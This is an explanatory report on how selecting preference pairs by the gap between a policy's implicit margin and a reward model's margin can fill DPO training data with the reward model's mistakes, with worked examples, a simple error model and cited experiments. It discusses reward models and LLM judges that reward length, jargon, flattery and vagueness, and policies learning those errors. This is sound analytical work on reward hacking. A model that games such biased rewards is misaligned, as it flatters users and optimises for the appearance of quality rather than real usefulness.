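# How model-driven selection of preference data can entrench reward model errors

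## What is a preference pair, and how do a policy and a reward model score it?

Developers often finish training a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer in each pair marked as better. A second model, the reward model, commonly marks the better answer, and some methods then keep only the pairs on which the reward model and the model being trained differ most. A large difference can mean that the model being trained has something to learn from the pair, or that the reward model marked the wrong answer. This report is about when this selection fills the training set with the reward model's mistakes, and what can prevent it.

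A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, with a label marking which one is preferred. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use an example from PRISM, a collection of people's judgements on the answers of 21 language models. The prompt asks who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source, and the person chose that answer. The chosen answer was correct, but it was also longer and more polite, and the label doesn't show which of these qualities led the person to choose it.

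Preference labels can come from people, a language model or a reward model. In the procedure described in *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023), a language model writes both answers and people choose between them. Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers look for substitutes. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider et al., 2026) used a large language model to pick the better answer in each pair. A reward model can also supply the label by scoring both answers, with the higher-scoring one marked as preferred. *Larger or Smaller Reward Margins to Select Preferences for Alignment?* (Huang, Wu et al., 2025) used datasets labeled this way. In these datasets, the explicit margin, which is the reward model's score for the preferred answer minus its score for the other, is positive for every pair, including pairs where people would choose the lower-scoring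 answer.

### From choices to scores

A reward model is usually a language model whose output layer developers have replaced with a small layer that returns one number for a prompt and an answer. Fitting it to people's choices requires a link between scores and choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The probability that a person picks A over B is then

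P(A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. To fit the reward model, developers adjust its parameters to make the observed choices as probable as possible. If A is the answer that the person chose, this means minimising the average of

−log σ(r(A) − r(B))

over the labelled pairs. Liu and colleagues point out that, when the score is a weighted sum of features of the text, this is ordinary logistic regression on the difference between the two answers' features. Only the difference between scores matters. Adding ten to both changes nothing, so a score has no meaning on its own.

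Suppose a reward model gives a long answer A a score of 3.1 and a short answer B a score of 1.0. The explicit margin is 2.1, and σ(2.1) gives a predicted preference for A of 89%. If this pair were in the human data with A chosen, its loss would be 0.12. If B were chosen, the loss would be 2.22, and training would push the reward model's scores strongly toward B. Training makes such corrections only on pairs that people have labelled. The scores for any other pair are extrapolations that the fitting procedure does not check.

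### From scores to a policy

The policy is the language model in training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train it to produce answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, a fixed copy of the model from which training starts. With π for the policy and π₀ for the reference policy, the objective is to choose π so as to maximise

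E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The first term is the average score of the answers y that the policy produces. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over the same answers. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they diverge, and the number β sets the weight of the KL penalty. Rafailov and colleagues explain the penalty partly by the fact that the reward model is accurate only for answers roughly like those it was fitted on.

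At the optimum of this objective, the policy's own probabilities reproduce the explicit margin. The argument takes two steps. First, for each prompt, the best policy is

π*(y) = π₀(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. (Putting this expression for r back into the objective confirms the claim: the objective becomes β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*), which is largest when π equals π*.) Second, write the rearranged equation once for A and once for B, and subtract. Z depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels:

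r(A) − r(B) = β log(π*(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π*(B)/π₀(B)).

The left side is the explicit margin, and the right side is the implicit margin, computed from the probabilities of the policy and the reference policy.

Rafailov and colleagues built a training method on this equation, direct preference optimisation (DPO). They treat β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) as a reward for any policy, optimal or not, and call it the implicit reward. They then fit it straight to the labelled pairs, without a separate reward model. The DPO loss for a pair with A preferred is

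−log σ(β log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − β log(π(B)/π₀(B))),

the same loss as before with the implicit margin in place of the explicit one.

Suppose that β is 0.1 and that, partway through training, the log ratios are +4 for A and −2 for B. The policy then gives A about 55 times the probability that the reference policy gives it, and B about a seventh. The implicit rewards are 0.4 and −0.2, so the implicit margin is 0.6, and σ(0.6) is 65%. The gap is the explicit margin minus the implicit margin, or 2.1 − 0.6 = 1.5. To close it, training would have to widen the difference between the log ratios from 6 to 21. In a long answer, small changes per token can add up to this difference, because the log ratio is a sum over hundreds of tokens. Before training begins, the policy and the reference policy are identical, so every implicit margin is zero.

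The equality of margins holds for any reward function, including a faulty one, so a policy trained to the optimum on a mistaken reward model ends up with the mistaken margins. It assumes that the policy is flexible enough to represent π*. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) drops that assumption and finds that DPO can then miss the best available policy even with unlimited data, while RLHF still reaches it.

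The DPO loss contains the label but not the explicit margin. If each pair has one fixed label, the loss keeps falling however large the implicit margin grows. It has its minimum at an implicit margin of 2.1 only if the labels vary as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts, with B winning about 11 times in 100. Huang and colleagues note that a reward model's labels do not vary in this way, so DPO keeps pushing the implicit margin in one direction, with no target.

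The implicit margin is also not a good judge of answers. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of how well reward models handle diverse preferences, includes two systems built on the same Llama 3.1 8B model. The explicit reward model ordered 68.0% of pairs correctly, while the implicit reward of a DPO-trained policy ordered 55.4% correctly, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Different training data may explain some of the difference, but *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) also finds that implicit rewards generalise less well than explicit ones. Developers therefore have reason to trust the reward model over the policy on average, but problems arise in the exceptions, where the reward model is the less accurate of the two.

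### How a reward model goes wrong

The true margin is the margin that the human preferences of interest would give, and nobody observes it directly. If the true margin in the worked pair is −0.8, people would choose the short answer B about 69% of the time. The reward model has then produced a reversed label, and training on the pair moves the policy in the wrong direction. If the true margin is instead +0.5, the label is right but the explicit margin is 1.6 too large, which makes it an overstated margin. The policy's margin of 0.6 already exceeds the true margin, so the policy has nothing left to learn about this pair, but the gap is still 1.5. An overstated margin does not change the DPO loss, which depends only on the order of the answers, but it does affect any method that uses the gap to decide which pairs to train on.

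Huang and colleagues give an example of a reversed label from a dataset in actual use. The reward model scored a wrong answer 6.2 higher than the correct one, while the policy's probabilities favoured the correct answer, with an implicit margin of −5.5. They computed this margin with a variant of the implicit reward that divides by answer length and needs no reference policy. The gap between the two margins was 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average. Such pairs also have a strong influence on DPO training, because DPO weights each update by σ of minus the implicit margin. That weight is 0.35 for the worked pair and would be above 0.99 at a margin of −5.5.

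Wrong labels do more damage when they share a pattern. Random errors, such as an annotator's slip, differ from pair to pair, so they slow learning but tend to cancel out over a large dataset. A systematic error shifts labels in the same direction whenever the answers have a certain feature. Labeling more pairs with the same reward model does not dilute this error, and the policy learns the feature more thoroughly.

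Length is the best-known such feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) used a language model to rewrite answers to exaggerate one feature at a time (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) while changing as little else as possible. They then compared the choices of four reward models with the majority of three human judgements, on 100 pairs per feature. Averaged over the five features, the reward models contradicted the human majority in 39.4% of cases, and for jargon and vagueness in more than half. Having more of the exaggerated feature correlated at +0.36 with being chosen by the reward model and at −0.12 with being chosen by people. The researchers designed these pairs to expose biases, so the rate on ordinary pairs is probably lower. A strong preference is also not always an error. The models favoured list-formatted answers 89.5%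 of the time, and the human judges mostly agreed with them.

The direction of the error can also differ between reward models. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older model rewarded the padding. Several newer ones, whose makers had curated the training data to counter a preference for length, penalised it and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Someone who knows only that reward models tend to favour long answers could therefore correct a given model in the wrong direction. All five models had a bias against expressed doubt, and their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer opened with an admission of uncertainty.

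Length and human preference also conflict in unedited text. *BiasReducer* (2026) draws a test set from some 140,000 human comparisons, keeping pairs in which people preferred the shorter answer even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model that favors length reverses labels on pairs like these, always in favor of the longer answer.

### Who supplies the label after selection

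Choosing training examples by their expected usefulness is an old idea in machine learning, called active learning. *Active Learning Literature Survey* (Settles, 2009) describes the usual cycle. A model starts with a few labelled examples and a large unlabelled pool, picks the examples that look most informative, gets their labels from an "oracle" such as a human annotator, and trains again. In the survey's toy example of 400 points in two classes, a classifier trained on 30 randomly chosen points reached 0.7 accuracy, while one trained on 30 points chosen because its predictions for them were least certain reached 0.9.

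Active preference learning aims to collect costly human judgements on the pairs where they help most. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) starts from the intuition that near-ties are the most informative pairs to ask about. The Bradley-Terry formula supports this, because the information in a label is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the predicted preference, though it also depends on how much the two answers differ in their features. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an exact tie and about 0.10 for the worked pair at 89%. Asking about a pair with a confident prediction is a poor use of an annotator's time if the prediction is right, but if it is wrong, the answer exposes the error and the next round of fitting can correct it.

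Part of this protection remains when the judge is a language model. Melikidze and colleagues select pairs using a reward model's scores and its uncertainty about them, have the judge compare the two answers, and refit the reward model on the result. The judge's label does not depend on the scores that led to the selection, so it can contradict them. But language model judges have systematic errors of their own. In the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, they chose the flattering answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. The survey *From Selection to Generation* (2025) warns that when language models label text that language models wrote, a feedback loop strengthens the labelling model's tendencies instead of correcting them.

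When pairs are selected from data that a reward model has already labelled, nothing outside the model checks the labels. *CoAct* (2026) defines active preference learning as a loop in which the chosen pairs go to an oracle for labelling. Here that step is missing, and the labels come from the same scores that are used to select the pairs. Selection therefore requires no new annotation, but it also adds no information about what people prefer. If people would choose the short answer B in the worked pair, an active learner that sends the pair to an annotator will probably find out, whereas a method that selects the pair for its gap of 1.5 trains the policy towards A.

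## How does selection by the gap between policy and reward model work?

Gap selection combines two older rules, one that selects pairs with a large explicit margin and one that selects pairs with a small implicit margin. Both rules improved training in published tests, but one often selects a pair that the other rejects.

### Two rules that conflict

The argument for large explicit margins is that a label records which answer is better but not by how much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Difference Optimization For Sample Reweighting In Offline RLHF*, multiplied each pair's loss by R^α, where R is the explicit margin and α is a number between 0 and 1, so that a pair with one clearly better answer counts for more than a near-tie. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with DPO on human-labelled dialogues and measured the result with a second reward model not used for the weighting.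 Plain DPO raised the average score by 0.058, and the weighted version by 0.107. The method assumes that the reward model's margins distinguish important differences from minor ones. In their summarisation experiment, the reward model that supplied the weights matched the human label on 71.5% of test pairs.

The argument for small implicit margins comes from active learning. In *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal*, Yang, Cui and colleagues (2024) started from a Llama-3-8B policy that had already been through one round of DPO. The policy wrote eight answers to each of 20,000 prompts, and the researchers picked pairs by implicit margin before labeling them with a reward model, which stood in for human annotators. Training on the pairs with the smallest margins worked better than training on random pairs, which worked better than training on the pairs with the largest margins. The policy's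 own ordering matched the new labels on about 55% of the small-margin pairs, compared with 61–63% of the large-margin pairs, so the labels on the small-margin pairs gave the policy more new information.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, applied the small-margin rule to data that already had labels, keeping the 10% of pairs with the lowest signed implicit margin. Before labelling, a small margin means a near-tie, but the lowest signed margins are the most negative ones, which belong to pairs where the policy strongly contradicts the label. Qi and colleagues justify their rule only for margins of zero or more and call negative margins undesirable, but their ranking puts those pairs first. Even so, models trained on the selected 10% beat models trained on the full dataset in more than two thirds of their comparisons.

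There is also evidence for the reverse rule. In *SeRA*, Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues (2025) kept the pairs with the largest implicit margins, on the theory that a policy learns clear preferences first and noise later. They too reported better results than with the full data. Which rule works better probably depends on how many labels are wrong.

Huang and colleagues illustrate the conflict between the explicit and implicit rules with two pairs from one dataset. In one, the prompt asks whether Tabasco sauce and hot sauce are the same. The explicit margin is 6.9 and the implicit margin is 6.3, so the explicit rule keeps the pair and the implicit rule discards it. The other pair is two nearly identical replies to an invitation to play a word game. Its margins are 0.7 and 0.8 in absolute value, so the explicit rule discards it and the implicit rule keeps it. Huang and colleagues would discard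 both pairs because the two margins in each are about the same size, which they take to mean that the policy has little left to learn.

### From an ideal score to a usable one

Their reasoning starts from the equality of margins at the optimum. If the target were the reward behind human preferences, the distance left to cover on a pair would be

M1 = |true margin − implicit margin|.

The pair from the previous section has an explicit margin of 2.1 and an implicit margin of 0.6. M1 is 1.4 if the true margin is −0.8, but only 0.1 if it is +0.5. Since nobody observes the true margin, Huang and colleagues substitute the reward model's margin and change the formula in two other ways.

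The first change removes the absolute value:

M+ = explicit margin − implicit margin.

M+ scores a pair by the gap you get when you subtract its implicit margin from its explicit margin. It uses this signed gap instead of the distance between the margins because DPO, given fixed labels, only pushes the implicit margin upwards. If a pair has an explicit margin of 2 and an implicit margin of 10, the distance is 8, but training on the pair would increase that distance. M+ gives this pair a score of −8 and puts it near the bottom of the ranking.

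The second change brings absolute values back, this time around each margin separately:

M_AP = |explicit margin| − |implicit margin|.

Huang and colleagues call this the alignment potential. When the reward model supplies the labels, the explicit margin is already positive, so M_AP differs from M+ only where the policy favours the rejected answer. For the worked pair, both scores are 1.5. If the implicit margin were −0.6 instead of 0.6, M+ would rise to 2.7 and M_AP would stay at 1.5. M_AP is meant to avoid selecting reward model mistakes, such as the mislabelled pair with a gap of 11.7, whose M_AP is 0.7.

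M_AP is highest when the reward model strongly prefers one reply and the policy has almost no preference. It ignores which reply the policy prefers. In the word game example, the policy's implicit reward is higher for the rejected reply, which gives a signed margin of −0.8 and an M+ of 1.5. M_AP is only −0.1, because the policy's margin is about the same size as the reward model's even though the two prefer different replies.

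### The role of β and the choice of implicit reward

The implicit margin is β times a difference in log probabilities, so β sets the weight of the implicit margin in the subtraction. The two older rules are limiting cases of M_AP. As β approaches zero, M_AP ranks pairs by explicit margin alone. When β is very large, the implicit term dominates, and pairs with smaller implicit margins rank higher.

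Between the extremes, β can change which pair ranks higher. Suppose one pair has an explicit margin of 3 and an implicit margin of 2, and another has margins of 1.5 and 0.2. Their scores are 1.0 and 1.3, so the second pair ranks higher. Halving β halves both implicit margins, so the scores become 2.0 and 1.4 and the first pair ranks higher.

Huang and colleagues set this balance by hand. They divide each margin by its standard deviation across the dataset, then multiply the implicit term by a factor between 0.25 and 5. The factor varies across models and experiments, and they list the need to tune it as a limitation. The rescaled score still ranks pairs, but a score of zero no longer means that the policy has reached the reward model's margin.

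A second practical problem is that DPO's implicit margin is zero for every pair before training starts, so M_AP would reduce to the explicit margin. Huang and colleagues avoid this by borrowing the implicit reward from Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, a variant of DPO that needs no reference policy:

implicit reward = β · log π(y) / |y|,

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. This is β times the average log probability per token, and it differs between answers even in an untrained policy.

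The substitution changes what the score measures. DPO's implicit margin measures how far preference training has moved the policy. SimPO's margin, computed before training, shows which answer the starting model makes more probable per token. The two can differ greatly. Meng and colleagues found that after DPO training, the preferred answer had the higher average log probability in only about half of the training pairs. Huang and colleagues treat the SimPO reward as a special case of DPO's in which the reference policy gives every token equal probability. But when they train with DPO on the selected pairs, the reference policy is the starting model, so DPO's implicit margin starts at zero for every pair.

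### What the experiments found

The main selection experiment used preference datasets that Meng and colleagues had built from about 60,000 prompts. For each prompt, the model to be trained wrote five answers, a reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers became the pair. The data therefore favoured large explicit margins even before selection.

Huang and colleagues built four training sets of about 24,000 pairs each. Three contained the top 40% of pairs as ranked by explicit margin, small implicit margin or M_AP, and the fourth was a random sample. They trained the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-9B on these sets with the SimPO loss and compared the results on two benchmarks. In both, a GPT-4 model judges the policy's answers against those of a fixed baseline model. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 general questions, and its length-controlled win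 rate corrects for the judge's preference for long answers. Arena-Hard has 500 difficult, mostly technical questions.

M_AP gave the best results for both models on both benchmarks. It beat random selection by 2.5 and 6.2 points for the two models on AlpacaEval 2, and by 4.7 and 7.1 points on Arena-Hard. Meng and colleagues report a standard deviation of a little over one point on AlpacaEval 2 win rates for models of this size, so the 2.5-point gain is modest and the others are clearer. M_AP also scored highest when Huang and colleagues used labels from a different reward model and when they replaced the SimPO loss with DPO.

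They then tested M_AP on new data. The policy rewrote existing prompts to make them harder or more varied and answered the new prompts, and the reward model ArmoRM labelled the answers. Each policy trained on 10,000 ordinary pairs plus 10,000 extra pairs, which came from unused original prompts, from rewritten prompts with the largest explicit margins, or from rewritten prompts with the highest M_AP. The table gives the Arena-Hard win rate followed by the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 win rate, in percent.

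| Model and loss | No additional pairs | Unused original prompts | Selected by explicit margin | Selected by M_AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, SimPO | 24.2 / 28.5 | 28.5 / 35.8 | 32.6 / 41.1 | 34.6 / 43.8 |
| Gemma, SimPO | 45.2 / 56.9 | 53.5 / 66.4 | 61.0 / 66.8 | 60.9 / 66.9 |
| Llama, DPO | 23.6 / 29.8 | 35.0 / 42.7 | 31.4 / 40.0 | 35.4 / 42.8 |
| Gemma, DPO | 46.0 / 54.0 | 56.4 / 62.6 | 56.0 / 63.3 | 56.6 / 63.9 |

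The benefit depends heavily on the loss. With SimPO, pairs selected by M_AP gave Llama 6 to 8 points more than pairs from unused prompts. With DPO, the difference was less than half a point for Llama and at most 1.3 points for Gemma. Comparing the two selected columns tests the score more cleanly, because both draw on rewritten prompts. M_AP was clearly ahead for Llama in that comparison, but the two methods were within a point of each other for Gemma.

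A larger experiment with Gemma started from 20,000 prompts, added rewritten ones, and kept the 30,000 pairs with the highest M_AP. The resulting policy beat one trained on the full set of about 60,000 ordinary pairs by 2.3 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 3.4 on Arena-Hard. Selection halves the number of training pairs but doesn't save compute on generating them, because the policy has to answer every prompt in the pool and the reward model has to score the answers before any pairs can be selected.

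Huang and colleagues also repeated the procedure with Llama over several rounds. In each round, the latest policy generated new answers to the same 10,000 prompts, and the researchers added 10,000 selected pairs. Performance rose each round and stayed above that of policies trained on unselected pairs. But the researchers tuned one training setting for these runs on Arena-Hard itself, which probably inflates the absolute scores.

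None of these tests compares the trained policies with human judgements. A GPT-4 judge can share errors with the reward model, and language model judges have biases, such as the preference for flattery that Bharadwaj and colleagues measured. If selection leads the policy to learn an error that the judge shares, the policy's benchmark score goes up. The results are good evidence that M_AP makes training more efficient as measured by these judges, but they cannot show whether M_AP also leads the policy to learn more of the reward model's mistakes.

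### Faster convergence, to whatever target the reward model sets

Huang and colleagues support their method with a theorem about training speed. It compares two ways of choosing the pair for each training update, one at random and one that always takes the pair with the largest M1. Let T_u(ε) and T_adv(ε) be the expected numbers of updates that each method needs to shrink the policy's initial error to a fraction ε. The error is the root mean square of M1 over all pairs. Theorem 3.1 states that, with the best step size at each update,

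T_adv(ε) < 0.5 · T_u(ε).

For each answer to a prompt, the proof tracks the difference between the policy's implicit reward and the target reward. The policy has reached the target when this difference is the same for every answer, since only the margins between answers matter. With the best step size, an update on a pair replaces the two answers' differences with their average. Averaging two values that are far apart reduces the overall spread more than averaging two that are close together. With n answers to one prompt, updating on a random pair multiplies the variance by 1 − 1/n on average, while updating on the pair with the largest M1 multiplies it by 1 − 2/n or less. For ten answers, these factors are 0.9 and at most 0.8. Cutting the error to a tenth, which means cutting the variance to a hundredth, then takes about 44 updates with random pairs and at most 21 with selected ones. In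 a simulation with ten answers, Huang and colleagues found a larger advantage, with random selection needing about six times as many updates.

The setting is much simpler than a language model. Every answer has its own parameter, so an update on one pair doesn't affect answers outside it. Labels are drawn at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, and the method chooses a new pair before each update. In the experiments, by contrast, the reward model gave each pair one fixed label, and the researchers selected all the data before training, using M_AP instead of M1.

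The case for this method depends on the selection reward being the right target. The proof uses a single reward function to choose the pairs, generate the labels and measure the error, but doesn't require that function to match human preferences. The theorem therefore still holds with a faulty reward model, in which case it guarantees that the policy reaches the faulty margins in less than half the time. In the worked pair with a true margin of −0.8, training moves the implicit margin from 0.6 towards the reward model's margin of 2.1. The error defined in the theorem falls from 1.5 to zero, while the distance from the true margin grows from 1.4 to 2.9.

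### DPO already favours disagreement

Even without any selection, DPO trains hardest on pairs where the policy contradicts the label. As Rafailov and colleagues show by differentiating the loss, the weight of an update on a pair with implicit margin m is

β · σ(−m).

If we leave out the constant β, the weight is 0.996 at a margin of −5.5 and 0.004 at +5.5. A pair on which the policy strongly disagrees with the label therefore has about 245 times (e^5.5) the weight of a pair on which it agrees equally strongly.

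Most of this ratio comes from the low weight of pairs that the policy has already learned. At a margin of zero the weight is 0.5, and even the strongest disagreement can at most double it. DPO starts with every margin at zero, so its weights diverge only during training. In SimPO the weights differ from the first update, because its margins are not zero at the start.

Rafailov and colleagues found that a version of the loss without this weighting could make the language model degenerate. They describe the weight as higher when the policy's reward estimate is wrong, but "wrong" here means contrary to the label. If the label is reversed, the pair keeps a high weight until the policy learns the mistaken preference.

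Selection by M+ adds to this effect, because pairs with very negative implicit margins are both more likely to enter the training set and more heavily weighted during training. Wang and colleagues combine the two in a similar way without discarding any pairs, by multiplying the DPO loss by R^α. Each update then has a weight of R^α · β · σ(−m), which is largest when the reward model is confident and the policy ranks the pair the other way. With α = 1 and β left out, the worked pair has a weight of 2.1 × 0.35, or 0.74. If the policy's margin were −0.6 instead, the weight would be 1.36.

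Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, select pairs on which the policy and reward model disagree. They object to choosing pairs by reward score alone, because a pair with a large score difference is of little use if the policy has already learned it. They score each pair by the log probability of the rejected answer minus that of the preferred one, which they present as a low-compute estimate of the size of the DPO update. They report a threefold saving in computation with no loss of performance. The derivation is less convincing than the result, because it keeps the sigmoid weight close to one half by refreshing the reference policy often, and the weight then no longer makes updates larger for pairs on which the policy contradicts the reward model.

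### Use in practice

A brief search of model reports from 2025 and 2026 found none that describes selection by the gap between policy and reward model. This is weak evidence that nobody uses it, since developers do not always publish their training procedures. For example, Meng and colleagues started from instruction-tuned Llama 3 and Mistral models, and they note that the developers had not disclosed their procedures.

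The developers who do report how they chose pairs used score differences. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes a family of models from a Japanese research consortium. The developers sampled four answers per prompt and had a large language model score them. They paired the highest-scoring answer with the lowest and favoured pairs with a large difference in score. To limit length bias, they excluded pairs in which one answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other. *DharmaOCR* (2026) describes small models for extracting text from documents. Its developers also filtered pairs by the scores of their answers. They regarded small differences between two poor answers as harmful and set no upper limit on the difference. Neither procedure uses the policy's implicit margin.

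Both projects then trained with DPO, which gives a pair less weight as the policy learns it. As training proceeds, pairs with a large score difference that the policy has not yet learned keep the most weight. Developers who select by score difference and train with DPO therefore get part of the effect of gap selection without computing a gap.

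## When do the largest gaps contain the reward model's mistakes?

A pair's gap is the sum of what the policy still has to learn (the true margin minus the implicit margin) and the reward model's error (the explicit margin minus the true margin). The worked pair's gap of 1.5 could be almost any mixture of the two. True margins of 2.1, 0.5 and −0.8 would give errors of 0, 1.6 and 2.9 respectively. The gap alone cannot distinguish these cases, but a simple model of a whole dataset shows which quantity is likely to produce the largest gaps.

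### Splitting the gap into truth and error

Write T for the true margin and E for the reward model's error, so that the explicit margin is T + E. Suppose that the policy has learned the same fraction k of the true margin on every pair, which makes the implicit margin kT. Then

gap = (1 − k)T + E.

As k rises, the first term shrinks and the second stays the same size.

To put numbers on this, let T and E be independent and normally distributed around zero, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. These values are illustrative, not estimates for any real reward model. The two answers are in arbitrary order here, so T is negative as often as positive, and the reward model reverses a label whenever T + E and T have opposite signs. That happens in 14.8% of all pairs. The error's share of the gap's variance is

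0.25 / ((1 − k)² + 0.25).

With normal distributions, this share is also the average fraction of any given gap that is error. At k = 0.75 the share is 80%, so a gap of 1.5 is on average 1.2 error and 0.3 truth that the policy has yet to learn.

The table shows how many labels are reversed among the top 10% of pairs under three rankings: the absolute size of the gap, M+ (the gap with the preferred answer first) and M_AP (the difference between the two margins' absolute values).

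| Fraction k learned | Error's share of gap variance | Reversed, largest absolute gap | Reversed, highest M+ | Reversed, highest M_AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 15% | 15% | 4% |
| 1 | 100% | 34% | 40% | 8% |

When the policy has learned nothing, the gap equals the explicit margin. A very large explicit margin usually means a large true margin, so selection finds strong pairs with correct labels. At k = 0.75, selection by the gap is no better than random sampling at avoiding reversed labels. At k = 1, the policy has nothing left to learn, and every gap is a reward model error. Among the 10% of pairs with the largest absolute gaps, about a third have reversed labels, half have correct labels but overstated margins, and the remaining sixth have correct labels but understated margins. M+ gives the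 understated pairs negative scores and leaves them out, which raises the share of reversed labels to 40%.

The same selection rule can therefore pick good training pairs early and the reward model's mistakes later. Error makes up most of the gap's variance once it varies more than the part of the true margin that the policy lacks. In this example that happens at k = 0.5, but it happens earlier with a less accurate reward model. If the reward model orders only 70% of pairs correctly, E has a standard deviation of about 1.4, and error makes up 65% of the gap's variance even at k = 0. With that reward model, the share of reversed labels among the largest absolute gaps rises from 7% at k = 0 to about half at k = 1.

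M_AP handles reversed labels much better than M+. When the policy correctly prefers the rejected answer, M+ adds the size of the policy's margin to the score, whereas M_AP subtracts it. But M_AP still selects its pairs at k = 1 because of errors. About 92% of them are correctly labelled but have overstated margins, and the policy has nothing left to learn from them. M_AP therefore mostly replaces harmful pairs with useless ones, and further DPO training on those pairs would push the policy's margins past the true ones.

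k can be nonzero even when selection takes place before training. Huang and colleagues took their implicit margins from instruction-tuned models, which had already learned a good deal about which answers are better. They also multiplied those margins by a factor, which changes the effective value of k.

### Rare, large errors

Normal distributions make extreme errors very rare. Real errors may have heavier tails, for example if a reward model is usually accurate but badly misjudges an unusual kind of answer. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes selecting only cases where the sum of a true value and an independent error exceeds a threshold. If the errors are heavy-tailed and the true values have sufficiently lighter tails, nearly every extreme sum comes from an extreme error, so the average true value of the selected cases falls back to the population average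 as the threshold rises. If the tail of the errors falls off faster than any exponential and the true values have no upper limit, that average grows without bound. The explicit margin is a sum of this kind, so these results apply directly to the k = 0 row of the table.

Adding occasional large errors to the example has a similar effect. Suppose that on 1% of pairs, the reward model's margin is off by a further 5 in a random direction. At k = 0, about 5% of labels in the top 10% are now reversed, as are nearly 40% of those in the top 1%. Stricter selection makes the labels more reliable when errors are purely normal, but with occasional large errors it can make them less reliable, even for a policy that has learned nothing.

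Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models and mostly found none. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 passages written by a Llama chat model. This is somewhat reassuring, but the passages continued five random tokens instead of answering a user, and the researchers measured the scores, not the errors in them. They also doubt that error and true value are independent in practice. For instance, a reward model that overrates length makes its largest errors on long answers.

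### When the policy is wrong too

In the simple model, the policy has incomplete knowledge but makes no mistakes. If its margin is instead kT + P, where P is its error, the gap becomes (1 − k)T + E − P. Some large gaps then come from the policy's mistakes, and training on those pairs helps. If P is independent of E and has the same variance, the share of reversed labels among the largest absolute gaps at k = 1 falls from 34% to about 25%.

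How much a disagreement reveals depends on how often each model is right. Take the pairs on which the policy and the reward model prefer different answers. If the reward model is right with probability a and the policy with probability b, and their mistakes are independent, the reward model is wrong on a fraction

(1 − a)b / ((1 − a)b + a(1 − b))

of those pairs. Two equally accurate models are each wrong half the time when they disagree. The 68.0% and 55.4% accuracies from *RMGAP* give 37%, only slightly above the reward model's overall error rate of 32%. With a policy that is right 90% of the time, the figure would be 81%.

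A typical policy's implicit reward may therefore be too inaccurate for its disagreement with the reward model to be good evidence of a mistake. The implicit reward tested in *RMGAP* was weak in every category, with accuracy ranging from 54% on reasoning to 56% on chat. But a policy with low average accuracy may still be reliable on some prompts, such as questions whose answer is in a supplied passage. A large gap on those prompts should raise suspicion that the reward model is wrong.

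Liu, Khajavi and colleagues (2025) give examples of both outcomes in *Targeting Misalignment*. They trained a policy and a smaller reward model on different categories of harmful content, then looked for answers that one model rated much higher than the other. In one case, the reward model gave a high score to advice on secretly dumping toxic waste, while the policy gave it a low probability. Neither model had been trained on that category. In another case, the policy gave a relatively high probability to an answer about grooming trafficking victims, and the reward model, which had been trained on that category, correctly gave it a low score. Both answers count as strong conflicts, and the conflict score does not show which model is wrong.

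### Errors that leave no gap

So far the policy's margins have been free of the reward model's errors. Suppose instead that the policy has also picked up a fraction j of each error. Its margin is then kT + jE, and

gap = (1 − k)T + (1 − j)E.

If j equals k, the gap is (1 − k)(T + E). This is the explicit margin scaled down, so ranking by either gives the same order, and the error's share of the variance stays at 20% however far training has gone. One would expect j to equal k if everything the policy has learned about preferences came from this reward model. If j is 1, the error disappears from the gap because the policy already has the same error.

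The reward model's mistakes are therefore concentrated in the largest gaps only if the policy has learned something more accurate from another source, such as pretraining or earlier training on human labels. A small gap is not evidence that the label is right. Liu, Khajavi and colleagues treat agreement between the two models as low-risk because they assume the starting policy is strong and generally trustworthy. That assumption fails for any mistake that the policy and the reward model share.

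The policy and the reward model are likely to share mistakes, since a reward model is usually an adapted language model too. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared errors more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they had neither in common. A more accurate reward model would therefore make fewer mistakes, but the policy might share a larger fraction of them.

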